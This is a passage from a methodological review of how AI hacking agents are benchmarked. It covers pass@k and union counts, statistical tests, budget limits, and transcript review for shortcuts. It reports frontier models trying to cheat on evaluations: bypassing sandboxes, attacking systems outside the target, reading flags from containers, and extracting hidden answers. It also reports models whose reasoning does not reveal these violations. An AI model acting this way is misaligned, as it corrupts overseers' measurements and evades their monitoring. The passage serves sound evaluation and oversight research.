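| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

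Codex solved the most tasks in both passes but cost about 2.3 times as much as the others. All three had the same spending limit, but OpenCode and Pi often stopped exploring long before they reached it. Two OpenCode passes together cost about $24 and solved 67 different tasks, nearly as many as Codex solved in one pass for $28. Much of Codex's lead may therefore come from exploring for longer, and an OpenCode user could get some of the same benefit by running it again.

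The ranking might also change with another company's model, since OpenAI designed Codex around its own models. Liu and colleagues ran most models in their makers' scaffolds, such as GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Their scores, listed earlier by model, therefore reflect both the model and its scaffold.

### Three counts from two passes

Codex solved 70 tasks in each of the two passes, but only 59 of them were the same. Another 22 tasks changed outcome, with Codex solving 11 only in the first pass and 11 only in the second. It solved the remaining 23 in neither pass.

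These results give three different measures:

- Pass@1 is the share of tasks that the agent solves in one attempt at each. For Codex it was 67.3%.
- The union is the set of tasks solved in at least one pass. Codex's union was 81 tasks, so its pass@2 was 77.9%.
- Reliable solves are the tasks solved in every pass. Codex had 59, or 56.7%.

The best measure depends on the use. An attacker who can keep trying without getting caught needs only one success, so the union is the better guide. A company that wants to run an agent once on each new version of its website would care more about pass@1 or reliable solves.

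Comparing the tasks one agent solves in any of several attempts with those another solves in a single attempt creates a false gain. Compared with itself in this way, Codex gains 11 tasks, or 10.6 percentage points, although the agent is the same. A paper that gives its own agent five attempts and quotes an older agent's single-attempt score makes the same mistake, and its agent gets an even larger advantage.

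The advantage grows with more attempts because each one can add to the set of tasks solved at least once but can't remove any. If an agent has probability p of solving a task, then in k independent attempts it has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving the task at least once and a p^k chance of solving it every time. When p is 50%, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one solve and a 3% chance of solving the task all five times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes the two measures as an optimistic and a pessimistic bound.

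Liu and colleagues use "Pass@3 (Avg.)" for success rates averaged over three attempts, but this average estimates pass@1 under the definition above.

A team can also create a false gain by choosing its best run after seeing the results, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns. For example, Pi's better pass had 58 solves, more than either of OpenCode's passes, but Pi's average is lower than OpenCode's.

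### Prompts, settings and newer models

Dhakal and colleagues next kept Codex and GPT-5 but replaced the default prompt with two versions that contained security advice. They then returned to the default prompt and tried two newer models.

| Model and prompt | Limit per task | First pass | Second pass | Average | Solved in either pass | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, default | $0.75 | 70 | 70 | 67.3% | 81 | $27.71 |
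| GPT-5, detailed task prompt | $0.75 | 64 | 58 | 58.7% | 68 | $32.81 |
| GPT-5, whole-system prompt | $0.75 | 60 | 68 | 61.5% | 75 | $32.28 |
| GPT-5.2, default | $1.50 | 84 | 82 | 79.8% | 92 | $50.49 |
| GPT-5.5, default | $5.00 | 96 | 96 | 92.3% | 99 | $69.53 |

Runs with either security prompt cost more and solved fewer tasks on average than runs with the default, although the whole-system prompt came within two tasks of the default in its second pass. Two passes are too few to show that such prompts do harm, but researchers who combine a new scaffold with a long security prompt shouldn't assume that the prompt contributed anything.

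The newer models made a much bigger difference. GPT-5.5 solved 26 more tasks per pass than GPT-5 in the same scaffold. It also had a higher spending limit, so Dhakal and colleagues checked how many of its solves had cost no more than the older limits. GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less each and 93 for $1.50 or less. The paper doesn't specify whether these counts cover one pass or both, but 89 is more than the 81 tasks GPT-5 solved across both passes. The larger budget therefore can't explain most of the improvement. Some of it could come from the newer model's knowledge of these public tasks, which this experiment can't measure.

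Changes within a single category of flaw are much less certain. On the seven business logic tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts (79%), GPT-5.2 in 10 (71%) and GPT-5.5 in 12 (86%).

A model's settings can also affect how many tasks it solves. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) tested different settings on 50 tasks from NYU CTF Bench with the D-CIPHER scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38 tasks with the default settings, but about 32 to 34 when it had to choose from a narrower range of likely words. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks by default and 10 when the team doubled the maximum length of its replies.

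The second result is hard to attribute to chance, but the first is weaker than it looks because the paper reports only one count per setting. Claude's 38 solves with the default settings are the highest count in all three of the paper's comparisons. If they came from a single lucky run, that run alone would make the defaults look best in all three.

### The architecture residual

MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 are scaffolds built for hacking. MAPTA divides the work between a coordinator, a part that runs commands and a validator that checks for a working attack. PentestGPT V2 adds 38 tools, a memory and a method for searching possible lines of attack. Dhakal and colleagues estimate how much such features add by taking a system's published score and subtracting the average single-pass score of a plain coding agent with the closest available model. They call the difference the architecture residual.

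| System | Model | Published score | Plain Codex, average | Residual | Plain Codex, either pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | +9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | +5.2 points | 88.5% |

The plain agent's union is higher than both published scores, but comparing a union with a single score is unfair and ignores cost. Two Codex passes with GPT-5 solved 81 tasks for about $55, while MAPTA reported 80 solves for $21. If MAPTA's figures are accurate, its design saves a good deal of money.

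These residuals are descriptive because Dhakal and colleagues didn't run MAPTA or PentestGPT V2 themselves. Their copy of XBOW includes repairs that the other teams may not have made, and the budgets and model settings also differed. Each residual therefore includes the effects of these differences as well as the scaffold's. Separating these effects would require testing both systems on the same targets under the same limits.

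The residual also depends on which plain agent is the baseline. With Pi, MAPTA's residual would be 26.9 points. Codex is the better baseline because a specialised scaffold should have to beat the strongest simple alternative. Small residuals still need caution. Dhakal and colleagues treat systems as practically comparable if the gap is 5 points or less, and one more Codex solve in either pass would have reduced PentestGPT V2's gap to 4.7 points.

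Comparisons are even harder to interpret when the models don't match. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compared an old version of PentestGPT, which used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, with a new version that used Claude Opus 4.8. The new system solved all three target machines in every counted trial, while the old one solved only the easiest. But the new system also had a different memory and worked without a human to type in its commands, so Lovelace and colleagues decline to say what caused the improvement.

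The same paper includes a better test of a single scaffold feature, a memory of earlier findings. The team ran the new system with and without it, using the same model. The system solved every target either way, so the solve count couldn't show a benefit. On one machine, the average number of planning decisions fell from 9.0 to 6.3 with the memory, but the team attributed this to chance. The agent had never repeated earlier searches, so the memory had no problem to fix. A fair test would need longer tasks on which the agent does lose track of earlier findings.

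### Cost caps, turn limits and token budgets

Testers have to stop an unsuccessful agent at some point. A cost cap limits how much they spend on the model. A token budget limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes. A turn limit restricts the number of rounds in the agent's loop, and a time limit stops the agent after a set period. Liu and colleagues set a turn limit of 150 steps for each website task and 500 for each network task, with a two-hour time limit for both.

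A cost cap favours cheap models, while a turn limit favours agents that do a lot in each turn. In Kassianik, Nelson and Singer's *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 24 tool calls per Cybench attempt and DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145. DeepSeek kept solving tasks after more than 800 calls. A limit of 50 calls would have barely affected Opus but eliminated many of DeepSeek's solves.

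Kassianik and colleagues ran each agent on 39 Cybench tasks, with three attempts per task and a budget of $2.10 per attempt. They then recounted the same runs, including only solves that had cost $0.80 or less. Raising the cap from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the success rate from 55.6% to 74.4% for Opus 4.8, from 76.1% to 86.3% for DeepSeek v4 Flash, and from 91.5% to 94.0% for GPT-5.5. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 was almost twice as large under the lower cap. The agents didn't know their budget, so they would probably have behaved much the same under a real $0.80 cap.

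Ordinary tests may use token budgets far too small to show what recent models can do. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks had no solves until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain cost more. Even so, an average attempt cost only about $10.

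*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed five attempts by each of ten models on 71 of AISI's hacking tasks. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds on what the models could do. The Decoder reports a similar effect in a study by Lyptus Research, which measured how long human experts need for the tasks that a model solves half the time. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

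A small budget can still be useful for comparing models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models solve so many tasks that AISI can't estimate where their ability ends. But a fixed budget hides some progress, because newer models tend to make better use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing all models over the same wide range of budgets and reporting the success rate at each.

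Testers also have to decide whether to spend a budget on one long attempt or several short ones. On Terminal-Bench, with 10 million tokens in total, McFadyen and colleagues found that one long attempt succeeded 65.7% of the time on average, while at least one of ten short attempts succeeded 72.0% of the time. With much smaller totals, the single attempt did better because the short ones ended before the agent could make progress. They didn't make this comparison on the hacking tasks.

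Finally, testers need a rule for attempts that end early. Kassianik and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if it exceeds the budget or the model refuses to continue. Lovelace and colleagues exclude refusals and runs that hit a limit while the agent was still making progress. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refused 106 of its 117 Cybench attempts and solved the other 11, so it scores 9.4% under the first rule and 100% under the second. Neither figure is a good measure of its skill. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, a new run scored 87.2%, although Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the runs.

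### How uncertain one solve count is

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the many tasks it could have included. A 95% confidence interval is a range that estimates the agent's success rate across all of those possible tasks. If the benchmark's tasks resemble a random sample, about 95% of intervals calculated this way will contain the true rate.

The usual textbook formula works badly on small benchmarks, especially near 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that its interval shrinks to nothing when an agent solves every task, as if no doubt remained. The Wilson interval avoids this. For n tasks and a solved share p, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

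(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Codex's 70 solves out of 104 give an interval from 57.8% to 75.6%. Claude Mythos Preview's perfect Cybench score on 35 tasks gives an interval from 90.1% to 100%. That interval includes the 92.9% published for Muse Spark 1.1, and the two tests also differed.

Repeating the same tasks measures only how much the count depends on luck in a particular run. The 22 tasks that changed outcome between Codex's two passes imply a standard deviation of about √(22/2), or 3.3 tasks, for a single pass. Most passes should therefore land within six or seven tasks of the long-run average, so it was partly luck that both came to exactly 70. Bjarnason and colleagues found the same problem in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, where the choice of run changed pass@1 by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, while many papers claim improvements of only two or three points.

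Two passes over 104 tasks also aren't 208 separate tasks. Entering 140 solves out of 208 into the formula would make the interval too narrow, because the second pass adds no information about how the agent would do on new tasks.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, McNemar's test compares them on the tasks that only one of them solved, since the rest don't favour either agent. If the agents are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solved such a task, as in a coin toss. The test calculates how often fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

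In the first pass, Codex solved 70 tasks and OpenCode 57. Dhakal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.015 for the difference. They don't report how many tasks only one of the two agents solved, but the exact version of the test gives this value only if Codex alone solved 19 and OpenCode alone solved 6. That would mean both agents solved 51 tasks and neither solved 28. If each of the 25 tasks solved by only one agent were equally likely to be solved by either, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 6, in either direction, would occur about 1.5% of the time. The same test gives a p-value of 0.023 for Codex against Pi.

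The software library *evalci* (2026) uses this exact calculation when the agents' results differ on fewer than 25 tasks. For benchmarks of 15 to 100 tasks, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a slightly less strict version called mid-p, along with Wilson intervals for single scores.

A small p-value from a single pass per agent is weaker evidence than it seems. Pi solved 19 tasks only in its first pass and 7 only in its second. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.029 for that difference, which would normally count as significant, although both passes used the same agent and model. The difference could be chance, since about one in five studies that check seven combinations would contain such a result. Or something may have affected the whole second pass, such as a problem with the model's servers. McNemar's test doesn't allow for that, because it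 treats the tasks as independent. The better evidence for Codex is that it led again in the second pass, by 16 tasks over OpenCode and 24 over Pi.

McNemar's test also requires data on which tasks each agent solved. From the totals alone, 80 solves for MAPTA and 70 for Codex, the p-value could range from 0.002 to about 0.24. It would be 0.002 if MAPTA solved everything that Codex did and ten more, and about 0.24 if the two overlapped as little as possible, with 34 tasks solved only by MAPTA and 24 only by Codex. Treating the scores as results from two unrelated sets of tasks gives a range of about −3 to +21 points for the residual.

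## Checking transcripts for how each flag was obtained

Confidence intervals and significance tests count every solve as legitimate. If ten of an agent's 70 flags came from an answer file, the interval around 70 is a poor measure of its hacking skill. Testers have to check the transcripts to find such cases.

Reading every transcript by hand is rarely practical. For one review of its hacking tests, AISI had 6,390 transcripts from nine models, many longer than 10,000 words. Testers therefore use language models for the first reading and leave the doubtful cases to people. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build and check a language model reviewer.

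### Setting the permitted routes

Testers have to decide which routes a task permits before anyone can recognise a shortcut. In the gardening-club example, they might allow the agent to exploit any weakness in the website and read any public manual, but forbid it from using write-ups of the challenge, the harness's files or the Docker service.

CAISI found that its rules for CVE-Bench were too strict in one way and too loose in another. They barred agents from using anything beyond the information, files and machines provided, although CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. They also didn't require the agent to use the flaw that the task was about. CAISI rewrote the prompt to allow source code, forbid published exploits and detailed analyses, and state that causing damage without using the intended flaw would count as a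 failure. After CAISI improved its prompts, its reviewer models also raised fewer false alarms.

### How CAISI's reviewer models work

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer model gets the transcript, a list of known shortcuts for that benchmark, and information about the task, including the original score and the intended solution. The list has examples of what to flag and what to ignore, plus an "other" category for anything new.

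Three models review each transcript. For each suspected shortcut, a model gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also mark that the shortcut led directly to the solve, which separates a copied flag from a failed search for a write-up. CAISI reports detections with an average confidence of at least 5, so one high score can outweigh two low ones, as with scores of 2, 3 and 10, which average exactly 5.

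CAISI deliberately began with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case that the reviewers miss. Early versions flagged, for example, every internet search or every solve that differed from the expected solution. Staff then read the flagged transcripts and narrowed the rules.

Many of the false alarms came from missing information. The reviewer models had trouble telling whether a run had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the score. They also mistook legitimate solutions to CTF challenges for shortcuts, because challenge authors hide flags in many different places. Giving the reviewers write-ups and solution files made them much more reliable. When the reviewers disagreed, staff looked for an unclear rule and rewrote it.

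CAISI's human checks guard against false alarms in the cases it reports, but not against missed cases. CAISI acknowledges that it may have missed some, and it gives no error rates.

### Pattern searches and human checks

Testers can quickly check every transcript with a simple text search. They can start with the first appearance of the correct flag, because the command just before it usually shows where the flag came from. If the flag never appears before the agent submits it, the agent may have guessed or remembered it. Testers can also search for Docker commands, the names of grader files and the addresses of sites that publish write-ups.

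Such searches find only what testers thought to look for. Dubois and colleagues searched hacking transcripts for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". They found a few but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The guide also recommends reading successful runs with suspiciously few steps, and runs by models that solve hard tasks but fail easier ones.

Reviewing transcripts can also reveal that a solve count is too low. When AISI plotted transcript lengths, it found that about 30% of one model's runs stood out at roughly 800 messages each. In those runs, 95% of the model's messages were refusals, which it typically submitted as flags. The runs counted as failures, but they didn't show whether the model could have solved the tasks.

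Testers who compare several agents should use the same reviewers for all of them. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), a study of how well models' reasoning matches their answers, tried three reviewer models and found that the choice affected the results. Dubois and colleagues note that reviewer models sometimes favour output from models like themselves. A panel of reviewer models from several developers may reduce this bias, as long as the panel stays the same throughout.

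People review the remaining disagreements, and they need to find the relevant part of a long transcript quickly. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that turns a transcript into an outline of the agent's activities, with links to the original messages. People should also read a random sample of the runs that no reviewer flagged, ideally without knowing the reviewer models' verdicts.

The required sample size depends on how reliably readers notice shortcuts. If a share r of runs contains a shortcut and a reader notices a share s of those, the chance of finding none in n runs is (1 − rs)^n. With a shortcut rate of 5% and a reader who notices 80% of cases, the chance of finding none falls below 5% at about 75 runs. A reader who notices only half would need about 120 runs.

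### How often reviewer models are wrong

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) measured the errors directly in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 search transcripts for signs that an agent had access to answers it should not have had, including leaked files, online solutions and apparent memories of the benchmark. People then checked 333 of the 1,081 transcripts.

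The table applies the measured error rates to an imaginary set of 1,000 runs, 100 of which contain such a violation.

| Reviewer | Violations found | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70 | 30 | 144 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 58 | 45 |
| Either model flags the run | 75 | 25 | 180 |
| Average of both scores, rounded down | 39 | 61 | 36 |

If GPT-5.4 were the reviewer, only about a third of the runs it flagged would contain a real violation, and it would still miss 30 violations. Averaging the two models' scores removes most of the false alarms but finds fewer violations than either model alone. CAISI's average of three reviewers may involve a similar trade-off, although its reviewers had more information about each task.

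The true miss rates could be higher. The people who checked the transcripts could see the reviewer models' verdicts, which may have influenced them, and they may have overlooked some violations. They also had reasonable disagreements about what counts as a violation. But Mohl and colleagues made little effort to tune the reviewer models and expect better ones are possible.

The reviewers had particular trouble with hacking transcripts, and wrongly flagged almost every CVE-Bench run, probably because looking for hidden information is part of the task. A general instruction to look for leaked answers is therefore of little use on a hacking benchmark unless the reviewer also knows what the task permits.

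### AISI's study of attempted cheating

In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reports results from its own hacking tests. The paper defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. The label doesn't imply intent to deceive. A language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and marked any attempt to cheat.

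All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The OpenAI models mostly attacked systems other than the target or searched the internet, while the Claude models more often tried to bypass the sandbox's restrictions.

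AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of attempts, and suggests that training methods matter more. That is plausible, but five models from two companies are too few to rule out a modest link, and the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

AISI calls its figures lower bounds because the reviewer model may have missed some cheating attempts. Any remaining false alarms would inflate the figures, and AISI says only that it worked to reduce them. The figures count both failed and successful attempts, and include runs in which the agent never got the flag, so subtracting 14.1% from GPT-5.4's solve count would be a mistake. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has gone undetected in those results.

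Asking the models was unreliable, because they didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts and described their own action as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the violation either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40%. Reviewers therefore need the commands and their results as well as the model's explanations. Reviewing may get harder, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening.

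Reading transcripts afterwards also can't stop an agent from doing harm during a run. In one misconfigured and therefore unsolvable task, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI added monitoring during runs after a later incident involving real people.

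Rates from one test don't carry over to another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in a test of how models behave when a task is difficult or impossible. That is about four times its rate of attempts in AISI's study. The newer GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the target in the same test. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Its rate is 4.1% on a test by the security company Gray Swan, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

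### Counting, failing or rerunning a suspect solve

When a review finds a suspect solve, testers can count it, mark it as a failure, or rerun the task with the shortcut closed. Some discard the attempt instead, which removes it from both the solve count and the total number of attempts.

Suppose two agents each have a 50% chance of solving any of 100 tasks honestly, so a fair test would give each about 50 solves. Both can read an answer file. The first agent tries every task honestly and opens the file whenever it fails. The second opens the file at the start of half the tasks, chosen at random, and works honestly on the rest. The table shows the expected results if testers catch every use of the file and remove the file before any rerun.

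| Treatment of suspect solves | File opened only after failing | File opened at the start of half the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Count them | 100 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Mark them as failures | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Discard them | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Rerun only those tasks | 75 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Rerun every task | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

A solve count that includes suspect solves estimates how often an agent gets the flag by any available means. This helps predict what the agent would do in a similar environment, but it overstates the agent's hacking skill. It also puts agents that follow the rules at a disadvantage, as CAISI points out.

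Counting suspect solves as failures estimates how often the agent got the flag by a permitted route in that particular test. This accurately reflects the ability of an agent that cheats only when it is stuck, but underestimates the ability of one that opens a file containing the answer before trying to solve the task. GPT-5.4's clean solves on Cybench rose once a rule forbade looking up solutions, which suggests that this underestimation does occur.

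A rerun estimates what the agent can do without the shortcut, which is usually what readers want to know. But rerunning only the suspect tasks can give an agent a second chance at the tasks it failed, which is how the first agent reaches 75. Rerunning every task where the shortcut was available avoids this but requires more runs.

CAISI suggests discarding suspect runs when they are rare and automatically counting them as failures when they are common. Discarding a few runs makes little difference to the results, but discarding becomes misleading when agents cheat mainly on hard tasks, because the remaining runs are on easier ones.

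METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR reports a time horizon instead of a solve count. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave three estimates from the same data.

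| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mark as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while the top of the interval under the standard rule is eight times the bottom. The scoring rule therefore mattered more than the statistical uncertainty METR calculated for its usual method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

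A time horizon is especially sensitive to this choice because it depends heavily on a few long tasks. If a model seems to succeed on most of them, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any task in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Its summary includes no results from a rerun with the loopholes closed, which would have been the most direct way to narrow the range.

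### Hard cases

An agent that exploits a real flaw the task's author overlooked has broken in without solving the set problem. This case is fairly easy to handle, because testers who record how the agent got in can report both the number of break-ins and the number of set problems solved, as ExploitGym does.

A weakness that exists only because of how the testers set up the target, such as a password left in a public folder, is harder to judge. The agent has found a realistic weakness if the real owner of such a system could plausibly make the same mistake, but it has found a fault in the test if the password is there only because the harness needs it.

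Some tests have no intended solution to compare with. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI's Zero Energy, a simulated company network, has no planted route for the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Giving reviewers the intended solution helped CAISI a lot but is impossible here. Reviewers can still check whether the agent stayed within the simulated network and kept away from the systems that run the test.

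Some shortcuts, such as searching for a write-up and finding none, contribute nothing to the solve. Mohl and colleagues' scale separates clear violations that don't seem to affect the result from those that change whether the agent passes. Testers could use the same distinction to decide which solves need a rerun.

Solves that rely on knowledge from training are even harder to judge. In one CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that is built into a public program, apparently from memory, because nothing in the transcript had revealed it. Both reviewer models and the human grader rated this only a potential violation. A human expert might also know the key, and it would work against the real program. But the solve doesn't show that the model could have discovered the key. Rerunning the test would settle that only if the key in the target were changed, because the model would still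 remember the original.

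## When two solve counts can be compared

A transcript review shows how one agent got its flags, but not how a second agent would have done with the same access. Published rankings often don't show this either. pwnkit, the developer of a hacking agent of the same name, ranks four systems by their XBOW scores: KinoSec (92.3%), XBOW's own system (85%), MAPTA (76.9%) and pwnkit (70%). The ranking has a column for each system's approach but none for its access, model or number of attempts. One of pwnkit's own flags came on a retry with a higher turn limit, and two tasks that timed out were counted as neither solved nor failed.

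### Splitting the difference

Let K(m, A) be the number of tasks that agent m solves under access condition A, averaged over many runs. An agent here is the whole system, including its model, scaffold and settings. Suppose one paper reports K(m1, A1) and another reports K(m2, A2). Subtracting and adding K(m2, A1) splits the gap between them into two parts:

K(m1, A1) − K(m2, A2) = [K(m1, A1) − K(m2, A1)] + [K(m2, A1) − K(m2, A2)]

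The first bracket is the difference between the agents when both have access A1. The second is the effect of access, meaning how many tasks the second agent gains or loses when its access changes from A2 to A1. If nobody ran the second agent under A1, K(m2, A1) is unknown and the two parts can't be separated. A gap of ten tasks could then mean that the first agent is ten tasks better and access makes no difference, or that the first agent is five tasks worse and access adds fifteen.

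Liu and colleagues' experiment with hints has the numbers needed for such a split. Claude Opus 4.7 found 20.6% of the website flaws when it had the addresses of the vulnerable pages. GPT-5.5 found 32.1% with the addresses and 16.1% without them. Opus's score with the addresses is 4.5 points higher than GPT-5.5's score without them. That gap is the sum of the difference between the agents when both have the addresses (−11.5 points, in GPT-5.5's favor) and the effect of the hint on GPT-5.5 (+16.0 points).

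The split can also use K(m1, A2), the first agent's result under the second access condition. Opus found 14.6% without the addresses, which makes the effect of the hint +6.0 points and the difference between the agents −1.5 points. Both calculations are correct. They differ because GPT-5.5 gained more from the hint than Opus did, so the size of its lead depends on the access condition.

Even the ranking of two systems can depend on the test conditions. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five older scaffolds on the XBOW tasks with several models. With GPT-4o, VulnBot solved 39% of the tasks and PentestAgent 34%, but with GPT-5, PentestAgent led by 49% to 45%. The condition that changed here was the model, but the same reasoning applies to other conditions. Each mismatch in tasks, grading, attempts or budget adds another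 term to the difference between two solve counts, and measuring that term requires another run.

Counts from different access conditions can still be ranked when the agent with less access has the higher count. If extra access never lowers an agent's count, the other agent would score no higher with less access, so the first agent would still lead under the stricter condition. This reasoning doesn't work when the agent with more access scores higher. The assumption is also not always true, since some agents in the CyberGym experiments filled their memory with source files. A narrow lead is therefore weak evidence even when the agent with less access is ahead.

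### A worked example on 104 tasks

Suppose agent P solves 90 of 104 tasks with Docker control, and agent Q solves 80 in isolation. A transcript review finds that P read 25 of its flags directly from the targets' containers. The usual ways of handling those 25 solves lead to different conclusions about which agent is better.

| Treatment of the 25 solves | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Count them | 90 of 104 (86.5%) | 80 of 104 (76.9%) |
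| Mark them as failures | 65 of 104 (62.5%) | 80 of 104 (76.9%) |
| Discard them | 65 of 79 (82.3%) | 80 of 104 (76.9%) |

None of these figures is P's score in isolation, but they help to set limits on it. If P's other 65 solves didn't depend on Docker control and its 14 failures would stay failures, its isolated score is between 65 and 90. Q's score of 80 is within that range, so it is unknown which agent would score higher. P would tie with Q if it could solve 15 of the 25 tasks by attacking the website.

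The score of 65 assumes that P couldn't have solved any of the 25 tasks. GPT-5.4's clean solves rose under a rule against shortcuts, which suggests that this assumption may be wrong. If P solved the 25 tasks at the same rate as the other 79, it would solve about 21 of them and score about 86. If it read a flag only after its own attacks had failed, its score might be close to 65.

Both assumptions behind the range could also be wrong. With Docker control, P could have read a target's source code or watched its logs, then attacked the website in the ordinary way. A reviewer who looked only for copied flags would count that as a clean solve. If ten of the 65 solves depended on such help, the bottom of the range would fall to 55. The top could rise if P solved some of its 14 failed tasks on another attempt, either by luck or because it no longer used its budget exploring Docker.

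To settle the question, P has to attempt all 104 tasks in Q's harness, with the same isolation, budget and number of attempts. If P then solves 84, Docker control accounts for six tasks of the original ten-task gap, and the other four are P's lead over Q in isolation. If P solves 74, Docker control added 16 tasks to its original count, and P is six behind Q in isolation. A gap of four or six tasks is small enough that the testers should repeat the runs before ranking the agents.

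Rerunning only the 25 suspect tasks would take fewer runs, but it would leave P's other 65 solves under the old condition. The testers could also give Q Docker control and compare its count with P's 90. That comparison would be fair too, but it would show which agent collects more flags when it controls the test machinery, not which is better at attacking websites.

### Published results on XBOW

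He et al. observe that the gains from specialised hacking scaffolds are hard to compare across domains because evaluations use different benchmarks. Several teams have used the same benchmark, XBOW, but their test conditions still differ.

XBOW (2024) reported the first score in July 2024, announcing that its own system had solved 85% of the tasks. De Moor repeated the figure in August in a comparison with human testers. David and Gervais (2025) reported MAPTA's result in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*. Jaswal and Baghel (2026) introduced AWE, which has a separate module for each of several types of flaw. Deng and colleagues developed PentestGPT V2.

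Unlike these systems, Shannon reads the target's source code. Its developer, Keygraph, calls it a white-box tester in *Shannon* and reports its score in *Achieving 96.15% Success on a Hint-Free, Source-Aware XBOW Benchmark*. The table also includes the results described earlier for plain Codex and for the systems that Bouchari and colleagues tested. "Not stated" means that the published account doesn't give the detail, and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

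| System | Model | Access | Tasks | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW's own system | Not stated | Not stated | 104, before their public release | Not stated | 85% |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | Web address and task description, no source code | 104, of which 43 repaired | Apparently one | 76.9% (80 tasks) |
| AWE | Claude Sonnet 4 | Web requests only, no source code | 104, repairs not stated | Not stated | 51.9% (54 tasks) |
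| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2, thinking mode | Not stated | 104, repairs not stated | Best of three | 85% (mean 83%) |
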